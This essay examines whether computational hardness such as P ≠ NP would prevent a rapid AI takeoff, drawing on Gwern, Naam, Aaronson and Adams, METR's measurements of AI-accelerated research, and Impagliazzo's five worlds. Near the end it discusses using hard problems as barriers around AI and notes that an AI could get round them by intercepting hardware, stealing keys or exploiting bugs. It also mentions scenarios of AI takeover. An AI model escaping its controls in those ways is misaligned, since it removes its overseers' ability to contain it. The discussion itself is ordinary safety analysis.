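Naam gave protein folding as an example of a problem that remained hard despite cheap computing, and even simplified versions of it are NP-hard. But in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments do. It had learned from about 170,000 known structures, and it only had to work on proteins like those found in nature, which evolution has selected partly because they fold reliably. The other problems Naam mentioned, such as simulating a drug's behaviour in the body, are still difficult.

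### What more computation buys

The premise that the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems leaves out differences in speed and resources. Two programs whose work grows at the same rate as problems get larger can still differ a thousandfold in speed. Gwern adds that an AI could use more computers or specialized chips.

How much this helps depends on the growth rate. The table starts with a machine that can just manage a problem of size 100.

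| Steps for size *n* | Largest size with a million times the computation |
|---|---|
| 2^*n* | 120 |
| 1.01^*n* | about 1,490 |
| *n*³ | 10,000 |
| *n*² | 100,000 |

In the first row the sceptics are right, because a million times the computation lets us solve a problem only 20% larger. If most of the obstacles to better AI were of this kind, neither faster code nor new data centres would help much. But exponential growth can also be mild, as in the second row. Growth rates also usually describe the worst case. The simplex method, a standard way of planning production and transport, can take exponentially many steps on specially constructed problems, but it is usually fast on real ones.

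### How much a small advantage matters

An AI that was only slightly better at each task might still gain a great deal. Most of Gwern's examples involve competition. For instance, a shipping company that removed the last 1–2% of waste from its routes would have a large advantage, because its profit is only a few per cent of revenue.

In chess, a small advantage on each move adds up to a large advantage over a game and near-certain victory over a match. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was about 2882, and the best program in 2016 was rated about 3358. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94% in each game against him. If every game had a winner, the program would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

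These examples depend on the winner taking most of the reward. Science often has no such contest, and a laboratory that can simulate molecules with 5% more atoms may learn only a little more.

Gwern also notes that humans came to dominate the planet with about 86 billion neurons each, 113 times as many as a cat, even though each additional neuron seems to have added less than the one before. But by the same count an elephant has 267 billion, so neuron count alone can't explain human dominance.

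Copying gives AI a separate advantage. Producing a champion Go player takes 15 years or more of training and a pool of millions of children who learn the game, but a copy of a Go program can be running on another computer almost immediately. Millions of copies of an AI no better than a person at any task could change the world without solving larger problems than people can.

In a passage that Gwern quotes, Scott Aaronson notes that P ≠ NP would limit human brains as well as computers. To defeat humanity, he argues, robots would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution. He also thinks P = NP might hasten a robot uprising but wouldn't guarantee one.

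The argument that computational hardness prevents a takeoff fails if any one of its steps is wrong. But refuting the argument doesn't show that a takeoff will be fast. Chess programs, for example, overtook people despite the game's complexity, but only after decades of work.

### Measuring the returns instead

Gwern concludes that anyone arguing for such a limit on AI needs data on how computation affects performance and how performance affects the world. Naam has since moved toward using such data. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, September 2026) argues from measured diminishing returns that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

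He cites OpenAI's records of its own research, in which its models succeeded without help 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. A project that needed twenty such tasks in a row would succeed about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰) if the model never noticed or corrected a mistake. Models can often retry, so the true figure should be higher, but research projects also contain longer tasks.

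In October, Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* considered the idea of simply running more copies of an AI. He finds that more agents solve many problems sooner but help much less with harder ones, though he admits that there is little experimental data. If he is right, copying itself gives an AI more labour but not much more insight.

According to Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Naam also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. New evidence against this came on 5 November. METR had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, and found that its models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

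Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of this acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. The figures cover tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version. Even if the figures are accurate, they don't refute Naam's main claim, because a feedback loop can double the pace of research and still be too weak to keep increasing it.

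### Are the basic algorithms near their limits?

In the early 2010s, some sceptics argued more specifically against a software-driven takeoff, on the grounds that many of the most heavily used algorithms are already close to the best possible. Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others is more than 2,000 years old, and nobody expects a much faster one. An AI that rewrote its own code would gain little by changing such algorithms. It would then need better hardware, which requires factories and people's cooperation.

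People who expected larger gains replied that the skills that mattered most were far from any known limit. At the time, humans were far better than machines at conversation, programming and recognising objects. Better methods might close those gaps even if sorting and division never improved again. They also pointed out that AI research was then only about half a million hours old, so a machine that could do the same thinking a million times faster would get through the field's whole history in half an hour.

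The sceptics answered that faster thinking can't produce an algorithm that doesn't exist. An AI might do the equivalent of centuries of work on factoring and end up with a difficult proof that today's methods are nearly the best possible.

Since then, machines have closed much of the gap in those three skills, in large part because of the transformer. That supports the people who saw room for improvement. But the progress took more than a decade and an enormous increase in hardware, so it is little evidence that the gains would come in hours.

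### Impagliazzo's five worlds

For AI, it matters more whether the problems that arise in practice are hard. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in. He illustrated them with a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, who as a child is said to have embarrassed his teacher by quickly adding the numbers from 1 to 100. In Impagliazzo's story, the teacher wants revenge, so he needs a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose solution the teacher can show to the class.

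| World | What is true there | Can the teacher win? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Every problem in NP is easy | No |
| Heuristica | Hard cases exist, but it is hard to find them | Only by working about as long as Gauss would |
| Pessiland | Hard cases are easy to produce, but not together with their solutions | He can stump Gauss, but he doesn't know the solution either |
| Minicrypt | People can produce hard problems with known solutions, so secret codes work | Yes |
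| Cryptomania | Codes also work between people who have never shared a secret | Yes, and he can tell another pupil the solution in front of Gauss |

P ≠ NP rules out Algorithmica, if we ignore randomized algorithms. It leaves the other four worlds, and one of them, Heuristica, would be nearly as good for an AI as Algorithmica. A SAT solver that was quick on all but one in a million of the formulas that people or machines produce would still find chip layouts, proofs and compact programs. An engineer who hit a bad case could change the design slightly and try again. Most of what people hope for or fear from P = NP could therefore happen even if P ≠ NP.

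Most cryptographers think we live in Cryptomania, because public-key codes have survived decades of attack. This is stronger evidence against a near-universal solver than P ≠ NP would be, since a code is safe only if nearly all its keys are hard to find. However, nobody has proved that we live in Cryptomania. As far as anyone knows, no widely used code depends on an NP-complete problem, so someone could break them all even if P ≠ NP.

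Learning is also limited in Minicrypt and Cryptomania. In both worlds, a short program with a secret key can produce output that looks random to anyone without the key, so no fast learning method, however well designed, can find the short rule behind every set of examples.

Codemakers choose hard problems on purpose. Half of all whole numbers are even, so a typical large number is easy to start factoring, whereas RSA-129 was hard because its makers multiplied two large primes. There is no sign that the rules behind language, vision or a drug's effects are hidden in this way, and children learn both language and vision.

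### Hard problems as a barrier around AI

The argument from hardness still has defenders. Keith Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, complains that people who fear superintelligence rely on the word "intelligence", which has no technical definition. Hardness has one, and it applies to every computer, however clever. Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013, expects hard problems to limit AI systems as they limit people. He also suggests using such problems to build barriers around AI, as cryptographers use them to build codes.

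The essay appeared in April 2026 on the website of Pebblebed, a firm that invests in technology companies. It argues against halting or nationalising AI development, either of which could hurt such investments. This is a reason to read it carefully, but whether its argument is correct doesn't depend on who published it.

Adams is right that no machine could plan without limit. An AI can't work out the perfect strategy for every large game, and Gwern agrees that complexity theory shows AIs won't be omnipotent. But people face the same limits, and chess programs still beat every human player, so we can't infer from these limits how far AIs could surpass people.

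The lack of a definition also weakens the argument from hardness, because nobody can prove that designing a more intelligent AI is hard without stating exactly what the problem is. Naam's *N*² is an assumption for the same reason.

An AI could look for ways around the proposed barriers, because a strong code protects a message only from attackers who try to break the code. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency got around encryption by intercepting computers in the post, tapping cables, stealing keys and exploiting bugs. The Indian Express notes that AI agents caused several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026, when nobody had a fast algorithm for SAT. Adams says he has no ready method for turning cryptography into AI safety.

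### The insights that remain possible

P ≠ NP would rule out one particular insight, a polynomial-time method guaranteed to work on every problem in NP. It would also rule out the cycle in which a fast SAT solver is used to find its own replacement, and the ability to get any reasonably short proof on demand.

Even if P does not equal NP, there could still be methods that work on typical cases, or that take more than polynomial time but are fast enough at the sizes people need. There could also be insights into narrower classes of problems, such as AlphaFold 2, which made the shapes of natural proteins easy to predict. It did not solve protein folding in general, but that rarely matters to the biologists who use it.

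A narrower insight could still apply broadly enough to cause a takeoff. AI laboratories write code, design experiments, choose data and train models, and a better learning method might improve all of this work without making SAT any easier. P ≠ NP, if true, did not prevent researchers at Google from finding the transformer in 2017.
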